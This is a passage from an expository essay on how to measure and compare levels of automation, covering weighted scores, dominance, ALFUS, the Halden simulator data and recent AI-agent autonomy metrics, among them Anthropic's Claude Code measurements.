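With four stages and three levels at each (manual, low and high), there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles. These form 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 distinct pairs.

Dominance can rank 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs of profiles, or 37.5%, and leaves the other 2,025 unranked. At each stage, there are six ways for the second profile's level to be at least as high as the first's: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 2. Over four stages this makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. The two profiles are identical in 81 of these, which leaves 1,215 pairs that can be ranked.

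With a finer scale, a smaller share of pairs can be ranked. Ten levels give 10,000 profiles and 49,995,000 pairs. Each stage now allows 55 combinations in which the second level is at least as high as the first, so the number of ranked pairs is 55⁴ − 10,000 = 9,140,625, or about 18%. The share falls because ties become rarer. On a coarse scale, two systems often have the same level at a stage, and a tie does not prevent one from dominating the other. On an extremely fine scale there would be almost no ties, so one profile would have to be strictly higher at all four stages to dominate the other. The chance of this is one in eight, the same as the chance of four coin tosses all giving the same result.

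These figures give every possible profile the same weight. Real systems are not a random selection of profiles, so the figures do not estimate how often dominance would fail in practice. A manufacturer's new model often keeps the old functions and adds one, as Airbus did with TCAS, and dominance can then rank the two models. Competing products that automate different parts of a job are more likely to resemble the two hospitals.

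Under the second postulate, a profile would become more automated whenever a higher level swaps places with a lower one at a later stage, so (0, 2, 0, 0) would rank above (2, 0, 0, 0). Together with dominance, this rule ranks 2,226 of the 3,240 pairs, or about 69%, and almost half of those rankings depend on the extra assumption. The two hospitals' systems still cannot be ranked. System B has its highest level at the last stage, but System A has high levels at two stages and System B at only one, and swapping levels between stages does not change how many high levels a system has.

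Describing the systems in more detail does not make it possible to rank them either. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if neither of two options dominates the other, adding another dimension cannot change this, because each is still better than the other on at least one dimension. If a hospital added columns for record-keeping and ordering supplies, Systems A and B would remain unranked. A pair that dominance did rank could also lose its ranking if the lower system were higher in the new column.

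Profiles with many columns are rarely comparable. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) shows that two randomly selected options become less likely to dominate one another as the number of dimensions grows. For three-level profiles, the share of pairs that can be ranked is 75% with two columns, 37.5% with four, about 8% with eight and less than one in 1,600 with twenty. Kaliardos, an FAA specialist, notes in *Enough Fluff* (2022) that a manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft design may have to account for hundreds of functions and subfunctions. He concludes that the question of how an aircraft is automated has no simple answer.

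### What a weighted sum assumes

The usual way to get an answer for every pair is to calculate a composite score. If a system's levels at the four stages are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, a weighted sum is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄,

where each weight w is a positive number that fixes how much a level at that stage counts. System B's score with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 is (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 12. The next table gives the scores for both hospitals under five sets of choices. The third and fourth columns contain the results.

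| Numbers for manual, low, high | Weights by stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 7 |

With equal weights, the two systems tie. If later stages count for more, System B has twice System A's score, and if earlier stages count for more, System A is well ahead. The last two rows use equal weights again and change only the numbers assigned to the levels. The ranking reverses between these two rows, even though high still scores above low and low above manual.

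If manual is 0, System A's total is two highs and System B's is one high and two lows. System A scores higher if high is more than twice low, that is, if the step from low to high is bigger than the step from manual to low. So the comparison depends on whether taking over the rest of a function makes a bigger difference than starting to help with it, which the labels "manual", "low" and "high" don't specify.

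The first assumption of a weighted sum is that the steps between levels are equal, or that we know their sizes. People often make this assumption without noticing, because they write levels as numbers and numbers are easy to add. The same dispute exists elsewhere in human factors. The NASA Task Load Index, the standard method for assessing mental workload, relies on subjective ratings of a task. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) challenge it in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* by asking what kind of measurement the ratings provide.

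The second assumption is that the weights are justified. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of composite indicators such as university league tables, explains that the ratio of two weights is a rate of substitution, meaning how much one variable must rise to offset a one-unit fall in another. With weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, one level of carrying out the action is worth two levels of analysis. A hospital that went from a pump that runs alone to one that only helps a nurse could keep its score by switching from fully manual to fully automatic diagnosis. Anyone who proposes these weights has to be willing to defend that exchange.

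The example also depends on a third assumption, that a high level at one stage can offset a low level at another. This can hide interactions between stages. Suppose that in one system a machine chooses the drug and a nurse gives it, in another a doctor chooses and a pump delivers, and in a third machines do both. With equal weights the scores are 2, 2 and 4, so the third system's score is simply the sum of the other two. But in each of the first two systems a person still chooses or gives the drug and so has a chance to stop a mistake, while in the third nobody does either. No choice of weights for the separate stages can represent that change, because it comes from automating both stages together. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) reports a recommendation to avoid plain sums when the value of a change in one variable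 depends on the others. The same recommendation applies when people interpret weights as measures of importance.

If one profile dominates another, it gets a higher score with any positive weights and any numbering that keeps the levels in order. For every other pair, we can put either system first by giving nearly all the weight to a stage where it is higher. A weighted sum therefore adds rankings only for pairs that dominance cannot rank, and those rankings depend on the choice of weights and numbering.

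### Counting automated functions

A simple percentage of automated functions does not avoid these difficulties, because it is still a weighted sum in which every function has the same weight and can only be automatic or not. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in industry, cites an International Electrotechnical Commission vocabulary standard that defines the degree of automation as the proportion of a system's functions that run automatically. Under this definition, the degree of automation is a fraction, not just a ranking.

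The definition doesn't depend on how big the steps between levels are, because there is only one step. But the result depends on how we divide the work into functions. If each of the four stages is one function and only level 2 counts as automatic, System A automates two out of four, or 50%, and System B one out of four, or 25%. If we instead count running the infusion as three functions (starting the pump, holding the rate and stopping at the end), System A automates two out of six, or 33%, and System B three out of six, or 50%, even though nothing in either hospital has changed.

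Kaliardos also treats automation as a yes-or-no matter for each function, but draws a different conclusion. Kaliardos considers whether a machine or a person performs a function to be a simple, objective fact, but one of limited value without a description of the function and its subfunctions. These can be divided without limit. A percentage can be useful for following one plant over time with a fixed list of functions, but comparing two plants requires the same list for both and some reason to think its entries deserve equal weight.

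### Weights from experts or from measurements

People who know the work could choose the weights. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common method in which each expert divides, say, 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the important ones. A hospital could ask doctors, nurses and engineers to do this for the four stages. This would make their judgement public and let anyone who disagrees recalculate the score, but the weights would still be judgements rather than measurements. An engineer may give most tokens to running the pump because it was difficult to build, while a doctor may give most to diagnosis because it takes the most training. Averaging their weights would give a result that reflects neither difficulty of building nor amount of training. The experts would also have to decide how far apart the levels are.

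Even weights that everyone accepts may not work as intended in a ranking of many systems. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the scores for publications vary much more than the others, the final ranking mostly follows publications. The squared correlation with the final score, which measures how closely a variable and the score move together, is then 0.78 for publications and 0.02 for each of the others. If all three vary equally but teaching and administration tend to rise together, the figures become 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. In six real indices, they found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. In most instances, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the influence the designers wanted.

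The same would probably happen with automation levels. If nearly every hospital in a survey filters alarms automatically, that stage will hardly affect their ranking, whatever its weight. Levels at neighbouring stages are also likely to rise together, since automating a later stage often builds on automating earlier ones. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each variable's contribution match its intended weight. It first standardizes the variables, expressing each value relative to the group's average and spread, so a hospital's score could change because other hospitals joined the survey. The method also takes the weights as given and provides no justification for them.

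Measured quantities are a better basis for adding, because some of them have a common unit. Suppose that in one ward sorting alarms takes staff six hours a day, diagnosing two, choosing treatments one and running infusions six. System A takes over the first two functions and saves eight hours. System B halves the time for sorting alarms and takes over the infusions, which saves nine. It also suggests doses, but staff check every one, so choosing treatments takes as long as before. We can add these figures, since an hour saved at one stage is as long as an hour saved at another. The total measures only staff time, so automatic diagnosis adds just two hours to it, even though it replaces the most skilled work.

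A hospital could similarly weight each stage by its expected harm, based on how often the machine will make an error there and how much harm an error will do. This would give a good reason for treating a pump differently from an alarm filter. But the weights would then measure danger, so if the manufacturer made the pump more reliable, its weight would fall and System B would appear less automated, even though the pump did as much of the work as before. Expected harm at one stage also depends on the other stages. For example, a doctor can sometimes catch a machine's wrong diagnosis before treatment begins.

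### The minimum, the maximum and scores in between

Other scores limit or forbid offsetting. The strictest uses the lowest level in the profile, so only a system with no manual stage can score above zero. The opposite approach uses the highest level, so one fully automatic stage is enough for the top score. Neither needs weights, and renumbering the levels cannot reverse a ranking. Both need a common scale, however, because someone must decide that "low" for sorting alarms is equivalent to "low" for choosing a dose.

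Systems A and B have the same minimum, 0, and the same maximum, 2. Such ties are common, since 65 of the 81 possible profiles have a minimum of 0 and 65 have a maximum of 2. If the minimum is used as the score, a hospital with one manual stage could automate every other stage without changing its score.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) uses scores between these extremes to measure how close AI systems are to general intelligence. An earlier proposal averaged a model's results in ten areas of ability, giving 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Fourati objected that in an average, excellent mathematics can offset a complete lack of long-term memory. The paper instead uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent that determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean (for four numbers, the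 fourth root of their product), and increasingly negative exponents bring the result closer to the lowest score. Averaging over exponents from −1 to 1 reduced the scores to 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

These scores expose weak areas, but computing them requires choices. A geometric mean is zero if any entry is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that number, because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati also had to choose the range of exponents. He rejected the minimum as too insensitive. He accepted that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

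A low memory score is a weakness in a model that is supposed to be generally intelligent, but a low level of automation need not be a weakness. The hospital may have good reasons for leaving treatment to doctors. Whether to penalise an uneven profile therefore depends on the question. The minimum level across the stages shows whether a system could run with nobody present, since one manual stage is enough to prevent it. The maximum shows whether a machine does any stage entirely alone. Neither measures how automated the system is overall.

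Another option is to report the range of scores that results from letting high values offset low ones to different degrees, as *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* proposes for composite indicators. If the range went from the minimum to the ordinary average, both hospitals would get 0 to 1. Unlike a single figure, the range shows how much the score depends on the method, but it still does not show that the hospitals automate different things.

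### Reporting the profile itself

The remaining reply is to leave the levels as they are. The scale that Save helped to develop has a separate column for each of the four stages. Above manual work, it has five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for selecting an action and eight for carrying it out. The project developed these levels partly from 26 examples of automated functions on aircraft and on the ground. Adding the columns would give carrying out an action the largest maximum only because its column has the most levels. Without a total, each column can have as many levels as the work requires.

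A profile also lets designers judge a change at the stage it affects. Save compares two kinds of tool that help controllers detect possible conflicts between aircraft. One checks for conflicts when a controller asks, and the other raises alerts automatically, which is a higher level of analysis. The automatic tool gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, it predicted their paths less accurately, and the on-request tool caused fewer nuisance alerts. The automatic tool would have the higher overall score in both places, but the controllers' choice depended on how one stage worked in their own airspace.

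Profiles do not put every system in order, so a hospital that wants a league table has to add assumptions. Long profiles are also hard to read or compare. The hospital can still use profiles to set a limit, for example by requiring that no machine selects a treatment at level 2. Systems A and B would both meet this requirement, but a system at (0, 0, 2, 0) would not, even though its total with equal weights is half of theirs.

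## Automation scores that have been tried

Several groups have nevertheless calculated scores. Some based them on people's ratings of missions or products. Others used records of what machines and people did, first in a nuclear simulator and more recently with AI agents.

### Unmanned vehicles

In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together people who worked with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles at more than 20 government organisations. They wanted standard ways to define and measure autonomy so that, for example, an army could state how much autonomy a new robot needed. After 17 workshops, Huang and Messina (2007) set out the first version of the group's method in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

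ALFUS rates a vehicle on the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its surroundings, and its independence from human operators. A washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, but NIST (2007) notes that this independence alone does not make it highly autonomous.

Evaluators score a mission by dividing it into subtasks and rating each one on several metrics. The metrics for independence include the share of mission time an operator spends intervening, the share of the plan people prepare in advance, and the operator's workload. Each subtask's score is a weighted average of its metrics. Evaluators then average the subtask scores to get a score for each larger task, and eventually for the whole mission.

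NIST illustrates the calculation with part of a reconnaissance mission. A subtask gets 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. Its score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. NIST's formula divides by the number of metrics, while an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With these weights, a subtask rated 10 out of 10 on both metrics would score 11. The group had not yet decided whether weights should add up to a fixed number. Until somebody wrote guidelines, it advised evaluators to use only weights of 0 and 1, which either leave a metric out or count it fully.

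The group also had trouble scoring a robot's surroundings. One proposal was to divide the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in five is acceptable, the ratio is 5, and if none is, the ratio is infinite. But a robot on a railway and a robot in a tunnel through rubble may both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through. NIST therefore suggested adding a rating of difficulty. It had not defined a scale for converting the ratios into scores. Without one, a single infinite ratio would make any average that included it infinite.

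ALFUS normally reports three separate scores. NIST says that averaging them into a single index is possible but probably over-simplified, and describes this as the general view in the group. It gives three imaginary designs that all add up to 15:

| Design | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 6 |

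The second vehicle does simple missions with little help, while the third does much harder missions but in easy surroundings and with more help. NIST left open whether the total would be a useful guide to a vehicle's capability.

The total has a more basic problem as a measure of automation, because only the independence score describes how people and machines divide the work. The other two describe how hard the work is. A vehicle's total could rise because its owner sent it somewhere more difficult, even if the operator had to do as much as before. The group discussed a similar question, whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot that needs no operator, and concluded that the two might have the same number but that the contexts would be totally different.

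The independence score also leaves out what the operator does while in control. If an operator controls a search robot for 10 minutes of a 100-minute mission, the intervention ratio is 10% whether the operator was steering it across a car park or deciding which part of a collapsed building to search first.

NIST recognised that averages can also mislead within one of the three scores. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out complex tactics, however good its tactical software, so NIST recommended using the lower of the two ratings in such cases.

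The group joined an SAE committee in January 2008. Other engineers objected that ALFUS required extensive testing and that each result applied to only one mission and environment. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* proposes testing a ground vehicle's components on their own and calculating one number, from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous. This should be simpler, but a number calculated without a mission cannot show how much of a particular mission the operator will have to do.

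The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that existing assessments of autonomy levels hindered design because they focused on the computer and neglected how it works with its operator (reported in Husar and Stracener, 2015). The board advised the department to stop debating how to define the levels.

### Machine activity in a nuclear simulator

ALFUS depends heavily on evaluators' judgement. A research team at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway, had a chance to use records instead. In 1998, researchers there had run an experiment in a simulated nuclear power plant with six realistic scenarios. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed the scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation.

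Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe what happened when they reanalysed the experiment. The results were ambiguous, and they wondered whether the experts had misclassified the scenarios. They therefore tried to work out the level of automation from technical records. The simulated plant had five kinds of automatic device:

- Interlocks prevent operators from taking certain actions in safety-critical situations.
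- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections keep it within safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

The data for each scenario covered how many devices were involved, for how long, and any "manual replacements", where operators did the work by hand. One index added up the activities of the controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another did the same with durations. Jamieson and Skraaning also combined counts with durations, left out the manual work, and calculated separate indices for different devices.

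None of the indices reproduced the experts' classification. Their results also differed so much that a scenario could receive almost any classification, depending on the index used.

In one invented scenario, three controllers run for an hour and operators step in eight times, for a minute each. In another, ten protections are active for half a minute each, and operators replace one device by hand for half an hour.

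| Index | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Number of automatic activities minus manual ones | 3 − 8 = −5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Minutes of automatic activity minus manual work | 180 − 8 = 172 | 5 − 30 = −25 |

The second scenario is more automated than the first if we count activities, but less automated if we count minutes. Both indices subtract human work from machine work, and we can't tell from the records which to use.

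Machine activity also depends on events in the plant. Protections act when something has gone wrong, so a scenario with many faults can produce a lot of automatic activity even if the plant's design has not changed. The original researchers deliberately let the level of automation vary with the events in each scenario, because they believed the two are linked in real plants. This made the scenarios realistic, but made it hard to tell whether an index measured the level of automation or how much had gone wrong.

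Jamieson and Skraaning offer what they call a pessimistic interpretation, that the level of automation cannot be separated from the work and may be an abstraction with no basis in reality. In their reply to Kaber, they call it speculative to place a process plant's mix of controllers, protections and programs on an ordered scale.

The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because it involved only six scenarios and a mismatch between the experts and the indices does not show which was wrong. The disagreement among the indices is a more serious problem because it does not depend on the experts' accuracy. It allows researchers who choose an index after seeing the results to get nearly any classification they want.

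### An autonomy score for AI agents

Records are easier to collect for software than for a power plant, and they are worth using because a system may behave more or less autonomously than its designers intended. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) points out that designers can specify a level of autonomy but observers cannot measure it once the system is in use.

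Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score for this purpose and test it on AI agents that manage supply chains. They count the tasks an agent works on and calculate two shares. The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, for instance by breaking a goal into steps. The consultation rate, CR, is the share on which it asked somebody for information or approval. The autonomy score is

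AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative and add up to 1. An agent that generates all its own tasks and never consults anyone scores 1. One that only does tasks it was given, and consults on each of them, scores 0.

In between, very different agents can get the same score. The table compares two purchasing agents under three choices of weights.

| Agent | IR | CR | Equal weights | w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = 0.3 | w₁ = 0.3, w₂ = 0.7 |
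|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its own work but asks about nearly all of it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Works through a given list and hardly ever asks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The first agent decides what needs buying, but a manager can refuse almost every purchase. The second agent's manager decides what to buy, and the agent then handles nearly all of it without checking with the manager. These divisions of authority are almost opposite, yet with equal weights both agents score 0.5, as does any agent whose two rates are equal. With unequal weights, either agent can score higher.

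Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority from autonomy, meaning how independently an agent makes its decisions in practice. Even if they did not intend the score to show who holds authority, they recommend that companies use it to keep authority in line with their policies. A manager could not do this from a score of 0.5 without seeing the two rates behind it.

The score also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. Suppose an agent receives three tasks, adds three of its own and consults on three of the six. Both rates are 0.5, and with equal weights the score is also 0.5. If the agent instead splits its three added tasks into 27 smaller ones and still consults on three tasks in total, IR rises to 0.9, CR falls to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.9, although the work is the same. The percentage of automated functions also depends on how the work is divided, but here the system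 being measured chooses the division.

### The score in a simulated supply chain

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score with the beer distribution game, a well-known simulation of a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Orders take two weeks to reach the supplier and deliveries take two more, so a company can easily order too much or too little. Each unit in stock costs €1, and each unit of unfilled orders costs €2.

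An AI agent ran each of the four companies for ten simulated weeks. The researchers wrote five sets of instructions, based on the levels of Feng and colleagues. The lowest level told the agent to leave every decision to the user, and the highest told it to work without any input. In each run, the researchers set one company's agent to one of the five levels and kept the other three at the middle level. They did twelve runs at each level for each company, 240 in total.

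The next table shows how a company's costs changed with its agent's autonomy score. The p-value is the probability of finding a slope at least as steep as the one observed if the score and the costs were unrelated.

| Company | Average cost | Change in cost if the score rose from 0 to 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
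| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The slopes exaggerate the differences between actual runs, because no agent scored near 0. Over the observed range of 0.33 to 0.97, they amount to about €135 less for the distributor and €44 more for the retailer. Neither result would be statistically significant after the usual strict correction for testing four companies. An analysis of all the runs together gives somewhat better support for a trend along the chain, with the slope rising by about €110 at each step from the factory towards the customer (p = 0.015).

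Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability and that more autonomy is not always better. The opposite slopes fit this conclusion. They also suggest that companies near the factory gain from independent planning because they face more uncertainty, while companies near the customer may need closer human oversight.

The experiment could not test the suggestion about oversight, because the simulated user was a function that approved every request. The researchers chose this design so that consultation would not influence the agents' actions. No user ever corrected an order, so human corrections cannot explain the retailer's lower costs at low scores. The different instructions may have changed how the agents planned, regardless of supervision.

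A weakness of the consultation rate is that it measures only how often an agent asks, not what the answers change. If an agent asks equally often, its score falls by the same amount whether its manager reads every request and refuses one in three or approves everything unread.

The average score was 0.83, even though two of the five sets of instructions told the agents to involve the user heavily. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that the scores covered a narrow range and that instructions may not fully control an agent's autonomy. They do not report which weights they used, so readers cannot tell how much the average is high because the agents took initiative or because they did not consult the user.

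### Keeping the highest rating

A company deciding how closely to supervise an agent may care more about risk than about autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, what the agent may do, how many people a mistake could affect, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are. The framework calculates the average but also keeps the highest rating, so that a high rating remains visible even if the other eleven are low.

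An agent is high-risk if it is rated 3 on any dimension or is at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It is medium-risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. To be low-risk, it must be rated 1 on every dimension.

Under these rules, the average never affects the result. If every rating is 1, the average is 1, which is below 1.5. If the highest rating is 2, the agent is medium-risk whatever its average, and if it is 3, the agent is high-risk. The highest rating alone therefore separates low from medium risk, although Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to do this.

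In one example, a decision-support system is rated 1 for autonomy because a person makes every final decision. Its average is only 1.42, but it is still high-risk because it may handle regulated medical or financial data, which gives it a 3 for data sensitivity. This is reasonable for a risk score, but not for a measure of automation.

A drawback of using the highest rating is that it makes nearly all possible combinations of ratings high-risk. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, only one is low-risk, 4,095 are medium-risk, and 527,345 (over 99%) are high-risk. Real agents are not random combinations, but of the seven types that Liu and colleagues rate as examples, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. They defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. A company whose agents were nearly all high-risk would still need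 another way to decide which to examine first.

A single doubtful judgement can also change the highest rating. Liu and colleagues say transaction agents can make payments and purchases. On their authority scale, an agent with full authority to execute transactions gets 3 and one that only reads or advises gets 1, but they give their example of a transaction agent a 1 and rate it medium-risk overall. A 3 would have made it high-risk. They acknowledge that different users may interpret the scales differently.

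### How much autonomy people give an agent

The largest set of measurements comes from actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Much of the data concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic published several indicators of autonomy and did not combine them:

| Indicator | Comparison | Result |
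|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns | October 2025 to January 2026 | From under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Length of a typical turn | Over the same few months | Steady at around 45 seconds |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | New to experienced users | From about 20% to over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | New to experienced users | From 5% to about 9% |

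A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is used for the length of a typical turn, and the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, is used for long turns.

The first and third indicators suggest growing autonomy, the second suggests no change, and the fourth seems to suggest that experienced users allow less. The two measures of length can differ because they cover different users and different work. A few users were giving the agent longer and more ambitious jobs while many new users were starting with short ones, so an average would have summarized both groups poorly.

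The last two indicators differ because they measure different powers. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, so a user who checks every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. A user who turns on automatic approval must instead step in after the agent has started doing something wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is roughly a move up from level 5, which requires approval. An experienced user can therefore interrupt more often while giving the agent more freedom.

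Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the company also notes that these users may be doing harder work, which would need more human input. Some people may also have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken time to change the default. The comparison does not show what would happen if the same person kept doing the same kind of work.

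On the most complex work, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest work, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions would lower Trumpler and colleagues' score because they count as consultation, but interruptions would not affect it because the user starts them. An agent that asks before a doubtful step could therefore score as less autonomous than one that carries on until somebody stops it.

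Turn length is also a poor measure of independence. If a faster model does the same job in half the time, its turns get shorter although the user has delegated just as much. Dividing the work among several agents running at once can also shorten turns. An agent that hangs for ten minutes has a long turn without being any more independent.

Turn length also doesn't measure capability. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the time. The ratio of these figures has no useful meaning because METR's measures the time a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. Anthropic does conclude from its data as a whole that models could do more on their own than people let them.

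For agents built by other companies, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as a request to run a program or send a message. It had Claude rate 998,481 of these calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the ratings for similar actions. Routine checks that a computer system was still working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Under ALFUS, the routine checks would resemble the washing machine, since they need no human help but are very simple. Claude's autonomy rating covered only how independently the agent seemed to act.

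Anthropic treats these ratings as suitable for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. It gave Claude no strict criteria for each level, and some of the actions may have been tests or simulations. An isolated call also doesn't show what happens next, so if an agent drafts a refund alone and an employee approves it in another program, the draft may look fully independent.

A later software-company study, *AI Agent Autonomy* by Jellyfish Research, uses similar indicators. It combines records from Claude Code with data on programmers' output from GitHub, where they store and share code. The study sorts agents by turn length and human involvement, deliberately without defining autonomy, and concentrates on the longest turns. It measures supervision over whole sessions because data on output fit sessions better than single turns. Leaving autonomy undefined avoids a dispute about definitions,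 but the choice of cut-off points still determines which agents count as autonomous.

### Following one system over time

Scores are easier to defend when a company uses them to compare an agent's current score with its earlier ones. The company can keep the same weights and definition of a task, so a change in the score at least reflects a change in something it measured. Trumpler and colleagues recommend setting an acceptable range during development and then monitoring the agent at work, because language models behave somewhat unpredictably and new kinds of task appear.

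Suppose an update raises a purchasing agent's initiative rate from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers its consultation rate from 0.6 to 0.3. With equal weights, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Both changes raise the score, so it would increase under any positive weights. The manager therefore doesn't need to settle the weights before asking why the agent consults half as often.

The score can also hide an important change. With equal weights, it would stay at 0.4 if the initiative rate rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and the consultation rate rose from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the agent would be planning much more of the work and people would have to review nearly all of it. This change would set off alarms on the two rates but not one on the score.

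Comparisons over time also require the users and their work to stay reasonably similar. Anthropic's longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced personal projects with more limited work tasks. The decline therefore does not show that any particular user became more cautious.

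Anthropic's staff are a more stable group, though not a fixed one. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two figures are more informative together, because fewer interventions with a falling success rate would have suggested that people had stopped paying attention.

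Regular measurement can also reveal changes that a one-off assessment misses. Liu and colleagues describe their framework as a snapshot and recommend repeating the assessment when an agent's tools, capabilities or uses change. A coding agent that needs approval for every action would score 1 for autonomy. If its users later turned on automatic approval and only watched it work, the score should rise to 2, even if the developer had changed nothing.

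## Whether more automation predicts how operators perform

A rough score could still be useful if it predicted something people need to know. For example, if hospitals with higher automation scores reliably had more trouble when a machine broke down, a manager could treat a high score as a warning without deciding how many levels of automation in diagnosis equal one level in dosing.

Many human-factors researchers expect more automation to improve results and make work easier while the machine works, but to make people perform worse when it fails. They expect this because people lose situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, if dosing software crashes, a nurse who has spent months approving its doses may not know which patients were due for a change, while a nurse who works out every dose by hand can carry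 on. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency, which lets people see what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems by supporting awareness.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments for which researchers proposed the three postulates about degree of automation. Depending on the experiment, people looked for faults in a simulated plant, made decisions with a computer's advice, or kept a changing quantity on target.

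A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference each experiment found, but few of the original papers reported them, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at 0. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

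The analysis used Kendall's tau to compare the conditions' order by degree of automation with their order by result. Each pair of conditions counts as +1 if the more automated condition had the higher result and −1 if it had the lower. Without ties, tau is the total divided by the number of pairs. Suppose an experiment compares three versions of a hospital aid, which makes three pairs. If the result rises with each increase in automation, tau is 3/3 = 1. If two pairs count as +1 and one as −1, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the most automated version has a higher result than the other two, and those two tie, two pairs count as +1 and the third as 0. A correction for the tie then gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

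The researchers averaged the taus, giving every experiment the same weight, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
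| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

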